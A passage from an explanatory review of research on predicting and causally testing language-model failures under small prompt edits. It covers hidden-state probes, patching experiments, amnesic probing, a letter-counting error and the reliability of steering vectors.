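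The model failed on 20.0% of the final high-risk rewrites and 2.5% of a low-risk control group. Among the final high-risk rewrites alone, the score had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.709 for the clean answer margin. This comparison is fairer than the one over all the checked rewrites (0.905 against 0.740), because the full set was chosen to include both extremes of the score.

The risk estimates were less accurate than the ranking:

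| Predicted risk | Rewrites that failed |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 0.4% |
| 5% to 10% | 5.1% |
| 10% to 25% | 11.2% |
| 25% to 50% | 19.3% |
| 50% to 75% | 39.5% |
| 75% to 100% | 57.4% |

Rewrites with higher predicted risk failed more often, but the score overestimated the risk over most of its range. The search had favoured rewrites with high scores, which would cause some overestimation by itself.

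The score did worse on ReClor, the set of logic questions, where Hu and colleagues applied the weights from MMLU without refitting them. Qwen failed on 15 of 604 rewrites (2.5%). The score's AUROC was 0.926, while the clean answer margin alone reached 0.956, so adding the hidden-state measurements, which had helped a lot on MMLU, made the ranking slightly worse.

The average predicted risk was 10.0%, four times the observed failure rate. Refitting on ReClor could correct that, but fifteen failures are too few for a reliable fit or for telling which predictor is better. The two scores differ by 0.03, while the standard error of an AUROC near 0.93 would be about 0.05 if the rewrites were independent.

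Hu and colleagues then replaced the gain with the size of the displacement leaving the block. This adds no information, since the outgoing size is the incoming size times the gain, but a logistic regression weighs the two forms differently. The new version scored 0.978 on ReClor, higher than the margin. They devised it after seeing the first version fall short, so the result needs confirming on other data. For Gemma, they had fixed both versions beforehand. The new one scored 0.969 and the old one 0.934, but these scores rest on 14 failures, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

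Finally, computing the score requires the clean version of every question. A user who types a misspelt question doesn't supply the correctly spelt one, so the displacement can't be measured. Someone who has both versions can instead run the last ten of Qwen's 64 layers and compare the answers. The score also covers only questions that the model answers correctly in their original form. It is useful for showing which changes inside the model accompany failures, and roughly where they occur.

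### Predicting insecure code from the prompt

A probe on the edited prompt alone doesn't have this problem. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested such probes on code generation in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*. The benchmark they used covers five programming languages and tests separately whether each program works and whether it is secure. For every token in a prompt, they made 18 small edits, each of which replaced one character, replaced three characters, or swapped the token for a similar one. They ran the edited prompts through three open coding models with 30 to 70 billion parameters.

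Changing a single character in a prompt could make the generated code insecure. One prompt asked DeepSeek-Coder for a function that unpacks an archive into a given folder. With the original prompt, the model's code checked that every file would end up inside that folder. When an edit changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the computer. Rounding noise can't explain many such changes, because three runs of each unedited prompt gave different test results in only 2 of 324 cases.

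Edits did more harm than good overall, and edits in the middle of the prompt did the most harm. For most tokens, only a few of the 18 edits affected the code's security, so the exact replacement often mattered as well as its position.

Sternfeld and colleagues then trained probes on the last prompt token's hidden state to predict whether the code would be both working and secure. Some probes were linear and some were small neural networks. The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each model, but it depended on the type of vulnerability:

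| Type of flaw | Examples (AUROC) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input checks | Command injection (0.830), SQL injection (0.780), XPath injection (0.640) | 0.753 |
| Insecure defaults | AES encryption (0.761), predictable salt (0.698), DSA keys (0.584) | 0.674 |

Code with a missing input check passes user input straight into something sensitive, such as a database query or a file path. The usual fix adds a statement that validates the input or makes it harmless. Code with an insecure default has the right structure but uses a weak setting, such as a key that is too short.

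Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on when the model makes each choice. Adding a check changes the function's structure, so the model may choose whether to include one before it writes any code, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt can reflect that choice. A key size is a single number in an otherwise identical line, so the model can leave that choice until it reaches the number, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt then contains little about it.

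Two exceptions fit the explanation. AES encryption, whose secure version takes several extra statements, scored well above the other insecure defaults. XPath injection, whose fix only alters the text of a query, had the lowest score among the missing checks. A direct test would be to train probes on hidden states recorded while the model writes the code. If the explanation is right, those probes should do much better on insecure defaults and only a little better on missing checks.

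The difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the 18 flaws by hand, and their description of the groups follows the pattern of high and low scores. If they grouped the flaws after seeing the scores, the p-value is too small.

The probes were also tested on an easier problem than a programmer would face. Each probe covered one type of flaw, in one language and one model. It was trained on 80% of the edited prompts and tested on the other 20%, so it was never tested on a new kind of task. Probes were trained only where at least 10% of the edits had changed the result. Comparing two types of flaw also doesn't show whether a probe is a better predictor than the model's own uncertainty, which is harder to define for a whole program than for a one-letter answer.

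### Probes against output uncertainty

Mishra and colleagues did make that comparison. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They used a computer algebra program to prove that the detail couldn't affect the answer, which is a much stronger guarantee than an audit by a language model.

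In that example, Qwen2.5-7B answered 36 joules every time, but the log-probability it gave the correct answer fell by 1.03 as the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres, which cut the probability to about a third of its earlier value. Mishra and colleagues called a set sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5, so they measured lost confidence, which does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Half of the 140 sets were sensitive in Qwen.

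They trained a linear probe on the last prompt token's hidden state, averaged over the four versions, and tested it on whole sets that it had not seen. These are the AUROCs for predicting sensitivity:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.760 |
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.727 |
| Word frequencies in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Language model as judge | 0.480 |

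The probe looks good compared with word frequencies, but its lead over entropy was 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to 0.141), and 135 sets are too few to show which is better. Its 0.760 was the best result from 28 layers, with no correction for picking the best one, and 71% of the test sets shared a template with a training set.

The first probe also had no advantage over one trained to predict correct answers, so sensitivity overlaps with difficulty here too.

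Results on ordinary, unedited prompts are mixed and vary by model. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared probes with measures of output confidence as predictors of whether a model's code would be correct. In DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model, which fills in text over several passes, the probe scored 0.842 and the best output measure 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 and the best output measure 0.703. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a probe with the entropy of the first answer token. Over all questions, including those the model declined to answer, the two were nearly equal in a Qwen model (0.877 and 0.879), but the probe scored 0.15 higher in a LLaMA model and 0.11 higher in a Gemma model.

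Some methods combine hidden-state measurements with output probabilities. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) pushed the final hidden state behind each answer token in the direction that most quickly lowered that token's probability. They recorded how large a push it took to change the top token, along with the entropy and the gap between the top two tokens before and after the push. A small classifier then used these measurements to predict whether the answer was correct. On multiple-choice MMLU questions, its AUROC ranged from 0.771 to 0.833 across four models. The best of the earlier methods in their table matched it on the smallest model and scored between 0.653 and 0.782 on the others.

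This approach needs only one run and no clean version. But the readout matrix converts the final hidden state directly into logits, so the pushes use much the same information as the output. The original entropy was also among the classifier's most influential features. Removing the features derived from the pushes would show how much they contribute.

### How often an alarm would be right

AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the edits that cause a failure, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of the edits that don't. If a share r of edits cause failures, the share of alarms that are right is

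0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1(1 − r))

The table shows this for 2,000 edited questions, with failure rates close to those Hu and colleagues found for Qwen on MMLU and on ReClor.

| | 8% of edits fail | 2.5% of edits fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 160 | 50 |
| Failures flagged | 144 | 45 |
| False alarms | 184 | 195 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 44% | 19% |

The detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in both columns, but at the lower failure rate four in five alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 92% at the higher failure rate and 98% at the lower.

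Assuming 90% sensitivity and specificity is also generous. If the scores of failures and non-failures are normally distributed with the same spread, it implies an AUROC of about 0.965, slightly above the best result on MMLU. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would have a sensitivity and specificity of about 69% each. If 8% of edits fail, 16% of its alarms would be correct.

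At a threshold that flagged 10% of the insensitive physics sets, the probe in Mishra and colleagues' study missed 71% of the sensitive ones, and the entropy baseline missed 64%. At these rates, if 8% of edits caused failures, about 20% of the probe's alarms and 24% of the baseline's would be correct.

Average precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, averaged over thresholds as the detector catches more of them. Hu and colleagues' score had an average precision of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.957 on the 504 audited MMLU rewrites, which overlap its training data. Random ranking would give an average precision of about 0.08, since 7.9% of these rewrites failed. The score is therefore far better than chance, but it would still often flag rewrites that did not fail.

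A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work well on another. On ReClor, the same score predicted four times as many failures as occurred, so a threshold set on MMLU would probably raise too many false alarms there. Choosing a new threshold requires labelled failures from the new dataset, and 604 rewrites produced only 15.

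## Testing whether a hidden-state change causes the error

Researchers can use the displacement and gain of a hidden state to rank rewrites by risk of failure. But a rewrite that shifts the last token's hidden state might change the answer through something else, such as the hidden states of other tokens. They test for this with patching, which changes the hidden state without changing the text.

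### Putting the clean state back

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, patch clean hidden states into the run on the edited input and measure the effect with a restoration score:

restoration = (G_patched − G_edited) / (G_clean − G_edited)

where G is the logit of the clean run's answer minus the logit of the edited run's answer. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it undid the edit's whole effect on the gap. For the swan question, G is 1.1 in the clean run and −0.4 in the run with the typo. If a patch raises it to 0.8, the restoration is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and the answer returns to "cygnet". The score is unstable when the two runs have nearly equal gaps, so *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, kept only prompt pairs whose gaps differed by more than 0.5.

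The best token position to patch depends on the layer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, deleted, replaced or misspelt parts of the input and then restored clean states one position at a time. In a small 10-layer network trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged position at the first layer moved the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an undamaged position had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all the effect came from the last token. They found the same shift in open language models. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also describes this shift, from the subject to the final token, in sentences such as "the linguist will see the student".

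A patch at the last token in an early layer will do little, even if the edit causes the error. Patching other positions requires the clean and edited inputs to have matching tokens, and many typos and nearly all rewordings prevent this. The last token always has a counterpart, so most tests on rewordings patch that token in a late layer.

### Rescuing failures in Qwen3-32B

Hu and colleagues took 187 rewrites that Qwen3-32B had answered wrongly, all from questions it answered correctly in the original wording. At layer 54 of 64, they replaced the last token's state with

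h + α(h′ − h)

and ran the remaining layers. With α = 1 the state stays as it was, and with α = 0 it becomes the clean state.

| Share of displacement kept (α) | Average rise in answer margin | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 0.50 | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 0.00 | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The graded response and the result of the opposite change are both good evidence that the displacement matters. Lengthening the displacement by 50% in 187 rewrites that the model had answered correctly made 9.6% of the answers wrong.

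Any large change to the hidden state might fix a wrong answer, so the experiment needs a control that moves the state equally far. On 72 of the failures, Hu and colleagues moved the state halfway back to the clean state, which rescued 51.4%. Moves of the same length in random directions rescued 2.78%, and random moves at right angles to the correction rescued 1.56%. These two controls are nearly the same test, because in a space with this many dimensions a random direction is almost always close to a right angle from the correction.

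The control's success rate is not always so low. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched states from a model's written reasoning into new runs on mathematics problems. When a patch had produced the right answer, replacing it with a random vector of the same length still produced that answer 20.7% of the time. Patches from a different example are a stricter control because they are real hidden states. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), such patches did not restore the margin of the target answer and often reduced it further.

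Late layers could also respond more strongly to any correction. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving every layer a correction of the same length, half the displacement at layer 40. The answer margin rose by 0.02 at layer 40, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. Sensitivity therefore peaks before the last layer they tested, although the increases at layers 54 and 56 are similar.

Random moves can't rule out a less interesting explanation for these results. With only ten layers left, the clean state may already encode the answer "A", so patching it in could copy that answer into the edited run without repairing anything the rewrite had disturbed. Testing this requires corrections from other questions with the same answer.

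### Changing only the direction

Hu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the displacement matters when its size stays the same. As described earlier, they split the displacement leaving a block of layers into parts parallel and perpendicular to the incoming displacement. For a question with one failed and one successful rewrite, they gave the failed rewrite's perpendicular part the direction of the successful rewrite's perpendicular part. The lengths of both parts and the gain stayed the same. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this is like replacing (1, 2) with (1, −2).

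The swap was accurate enough, given 16-bit rounding, for 44 questions. Giving failed rewrites the direction of successful ones corrected 33 of the 44 failures (75.0%). The reverse swap broke 15 of 44 correct answers (34.1%).

For comparison, they rotated the across part by the same angle towards random directions. This rescued about 39% of the failures and broke about 1% of the correct answers. The high rescue rate suggests that many failures depend on one harmful direction, so almost any turn away from it helps. A random turn rarely ends in a harmful direction, which would explain why so few correct answers broke. About half of the swap's 75% success therefore comes from leaving the failed direction rather than adopting the successful one.

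On the ReClor logic questions, the same procedure corrected five of seven wrong answers and made two of seven correct answers wrong. Seven questions are too few for a reliable rate, but the direction of the effect is the same.

The swaps show that two states with identical displacement size and gain can lead to different answers. But the researchers wrote the swapped state in directly at layer 54, so the model might never produce it on its own.

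### Weaker and negative results

In Gemma 4 31B, Hu and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state with the clean one at layer 38 of 60 and let the model compute the later states. This raised the average answer margin by 0.86 but rescued only 4 of 24 failures (16.7%). That rate is not directly comparable with Qwen's 80.7%, because the patch came earlier and the sample was different. An earlier patch leaves more layers in which the other tokens can reintroduce the edit's effects.

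In a second Gemma experiment, bringing a later hidden state closer to its clean version did not reliably repair the answer. The researchers pushed each state in a direction borrowed from another rewrite's correction, or in that direction's mirror image. Both pushes had the same length and, at the layer where they were applied, brought the state equally close to its clean version. On failed rewrites, with directions borrowed from other kinds of rewrite, the mirror images reduced the displacement at layer 45 by an average of 2.17, compared with 0.92 for the borrowed directions. But the mirror images corrected the answer in 3 of 96 trials, and the borrowed directions in 5 of 96.

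They also looked for a single component of Qwen that was responsible. They patched the output of one attention or feed-forward component in layers 53 and 54, choosing the component on one set of questions and testing it on others. Across 244 rewrites, the average benefit was indistinguishable from zero for all three kinds of rewrite. The test set contained only three failures, and the patch corrected none of them, although it reduced the displacement at layer 54 by about 10%.

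A closer look at the earlier questions suggested a reason. Some rewrites lower the answer margin and others raise it, so restoring the clean output raises the margin in some cases and lowers it in others. For the attention part of layer 54, the average effect was +0.38 on correctly answered rewrites that had lowered the margin and −0.40 on those that had raised it, so the two effects nearly cancel.

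Hu and colleagues then chose the component based only on its effect on failures, fixed that choice, and tested it on 250 new questions. The patch corrected 13 of 27 failures, while none of 108 random patches of equal size corrected any. The average effect over all rewrites remained close to zero, so the patch is useful only for rewrites already known to fail.

### Corrections tied to the answer order

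One control in that experiment showed that a corrective patch can encode the letter of the answer. When the researchers moved the correct option from D to B, a patch from the old arrangement pushed the model towards D and made a correct answer wrong.

They then tested the four rotated option orders, and 28 of the 32 affected rewrites failed in only one order. Counting each order separately gave 37 failures. The table shows how often different corrections of equal length fixed these failures.

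| Source of the correction | Rescued |
|---|---|
| Same question, same option order | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Other question, same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Other question, different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

If the patch worked only by adding a general "the answer is B" signal, corrections from other questions with the same correct letter would have worked about as well. They worked much worse, so the correction contains information specific to the question. It may still contain the answer to that question in a form other than the letter, which this control would not detect.

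The clean state must also come from the same option order. Patching in the component's clean output from the original order made Qwen choose the old letter in 400 of 1,614 cases (25%), compared with 8 without a patch. That patch was typically about five times as large as the patch from the matching order, so part of the effect may come from its size.

A correction computed for one combination of wording and option order has no guaranteed effect on another.

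### What the other tokens carry

Even fully restoring the last token's hidden state leaves the edited text in the input. In Qwen, replacing that state completely at layer 54 left 19.3% of failures uncorrected, because the last ten layers still attend to the other tokens' states.

Hu and colleagues tested 601 ReClor rewrites by inserting the last-token state from the edited run into the clean run. The full rewrite changed the gap between the correct answer and its strongest rival by 1.15 on average, ignoring the sign. The inserted state alone changed it by 0.90, and the two changes typically differed by 0.39. When they inserted the edited state at layer 52, the displacement at layer 54 differed from the one the full rewrite produced by about 48% of its size. The claim that a rewrite "moved the state and so changed the answer" is therefore incomplete if the evidence comes from one token.

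### Testing the crossing itself

None of these patches tests whether crossing a probe boundary causes an error, because they also change the state in directions parallel to the boundary. A direct test restores only the signed distance:

h_corrected = h′ + t·w/||w||, with t = distance(h) − distance(h′)

In the toy space with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the edit from (3, 1) to (1, 0) changed the distance from 1.6 to −0.4, so t = 2. The corrected state is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which restores the clean distance of 1.6 and leaves the rest of the edited state unchanged. The complementary patch keeps the edited distance of −0.4 and restores the rest of the clean state, giving (3, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, −0.6). If the correction along w restores the right answers and the complementary patch doesn't, crossing the boundary causes the errors. The crossing was a side effect if only the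 complementary patch restores them.

An older method deletes the probed information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the part of each hidden state that the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on the remainder. They repeated this until no probe beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, compared with its accuracy of about 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

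| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the most common label, yet deleting that information from BERT's last layer did not harm its predictions. The predictions evidently didn't depend on the information in that layer, though earlier layers may have used it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected BERT's predictions.

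The control shows that removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys most of its ability to predict words, so the fall to 7.1% in the first row is weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations in particular. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) revisits the removal step with two other methods. The analogous test for edit experiments is to delete the probe's direction from the clean and edited states and count how many output flips remain.

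### A right count and a wrong answer

A probe may also find the right answer in the hidden state when the model gives a wrong one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small open models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly.

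Venkatesh first ruled out two simple explanations for the error. Each list contained exactly ten tokens, so the tokenizer had not merged any words. The models also spread their attention over the list about equally whether it contained ten apples or nine apples and a banana.

He then trained a probe at each layer to predict the count from the last token's hidden state, using lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probe explained over 99% of the variance in the count from the first layer onwards, including the layers where the wrong answer formed. This is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only 13 lists, and each extra word also made the prompt one token longer, so the probe could have predicted the count from the prompt's length.

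To find where the error arose, Venkatesh applied the model's final normalisation and readout matrix to intermediate states (the logit lens) and noted the most likely number. In Llama-3.2-1B this was 12 at the start of layer 14, still 12 after the attention part, and 8 after the feed-forward part. The same happened for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words, so the feed-forward part produced 8 regardless of the list's length. In the other two failing models, the wrong answer also settled in a late feed-forward part, 86% to 93% of the way through the network.

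The last step was an intervention. Venkatesh set the output of that feed-forward part to zero:

| Words in list | Llama-3.2-1B | With layer 14's feed-forward part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of layer 26's feed-forward part with its average on lists of different words moved the logits towards the right answer at every list length, but never corrected an answer. It changed the answer for ten apples from 14 to 11 and made the only right answer in the table wrong.

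Venkatesh concludes that one late part of the network overwrites a correct count. The experiments support only the narrower claim that this part contributes to the wrong answer. If it merely blocked a correct count that was ready for output, removing it should have revealed that count. In the smallest model, other parts must help produce the error, or the probe detects the count in a form that the output cannot use.

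The wrong answer also depended on the separator between the apples. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, new lines or vertical bars separated them. A small edit can therefore flip the output by changing how late layers respond, even if a probe for the count finds the right number before and after the edit.

### States that move while the answer holds

The opposite case is more common. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, gave 16 open models 4,411 factual and mathematical questions, and also reworded them, changed their format, added context and translated them. For each question they measured how far the late-layer state moved, after removing the shift common to all questions, and divided this by the typical distance between two different questions of the same type. Their stability score is

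stability = 1 / (1 + average movement)

Qwen2.5-7B had an average stability of 0.41 on factual questions, which corresponds to a movement of about 1.5. The edits typically moved its hidden states further than the distance between two different facts, yet it answered 81% of the altered questions correctly.

Hidden-state movement was still related to errors. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, it answered 83.8% of the altered versions correctly when the state was stable and 66.3% when it was not. Shi and colleagues measured stability on some kinds of alteration and accuracy on another, so the two measures came from different altered questions. However, they did not intervene on the states, so the movement may not have caused the errors. Harder questions could have both less stable states and answers that change more easily.

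Garg and Beck looked for a difference between damaged inputs that models still answered correctly and those they got wrong. They moved the last token's hidden state from clean to damaged in four steps and compared the actual change in a logit with the change predicted from the slope at the clean state. The prediction error was about twice as large for failures a quarter of the way along and about four times as large at the end. They interpret this as failures entering regions where the logit's response is more curved, and argue that a longer displacement alone would keep this ratio constant.

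That argument is incomplete, because the ratio would also stay constant if the error grew with the square of the step, as simple curvature implies. A growing ratio suggests a less regular response, such as a sharp transition partway along the path, which longer displacements are more likely to reach. Greater length and greater curvature could both contribute.

### When one fixed direction works

Hu and colleagues computed a new correction for each input, which required the clean version of every question. A single correction that worked for all inputs would be more useful. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, are an attempt at this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates when they work.

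The steering vector s is the difference between two mean hidden states. Braun calculated s separately for each of 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using 250 pairs of hidden states from Llama 2-7B-Chat. In each pair, one state came from a prompt with the answer that showed the behaviour and the other from the same prompt with the opposite answer. He then added s to the model's hidden states on 500 other questions and measured the change in the logit gap between the two answers.

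Adding s moves every state the same distance towards the positive side of the difference-of-means boundary. On average this also moved the output towards the positive answer, but the output moved towards the negative answer for 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the prompts used to calculate s. For single behaviours, the share that moved the wrong way ranged from 3% to 50%. This is direct evidence against treating a probe boundary as the model's own decision boundary.

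Two measurements predicted which behaviours would respond. One is the average cosine between s and the individual differences averaged to produce it. Suppose the differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1) for one behaviour, and (1, 3) and (1, −3) for another. All four have length 3.16. The first pair averages to (3, 0), which has a cosine of 0.95 with each difference. The second pair averages to (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.32 with each difference. The differences in the second pair largely cancel, so s describes neither of them well.

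The other predictor is how clearly the two classes separate along s. Braun divides the gap between the class averages by the typical spread within a class:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻) / 2)

Behaviours with a higher cosine or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Braun tried seven ways of writing the prompts. The resulting vectors had cosines with one another from 0.07 to 0.86, but none was consistently better. He concludes that the unreliable behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model. The evidence is a correlation in one 7-billion-parameter model on two-choice questions.

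Braun's first predictor can also be applied to edits by computing the corrections h − h′ for many failed inputs and measuring how well they agree. For the 48 Gemma rewrites, Hu and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between corrections for the same kind of rewrite and 0.34 between different kinds. Unrelated directions in 5,376 dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the corrections point in substantially similar directions. Even so, one rewrite's correction did not reliably repair another. Corrections borrowed from the same kind of rewrite rescued 5 of 96 trials, while a rewrite's own correction rescued 3 of 24.
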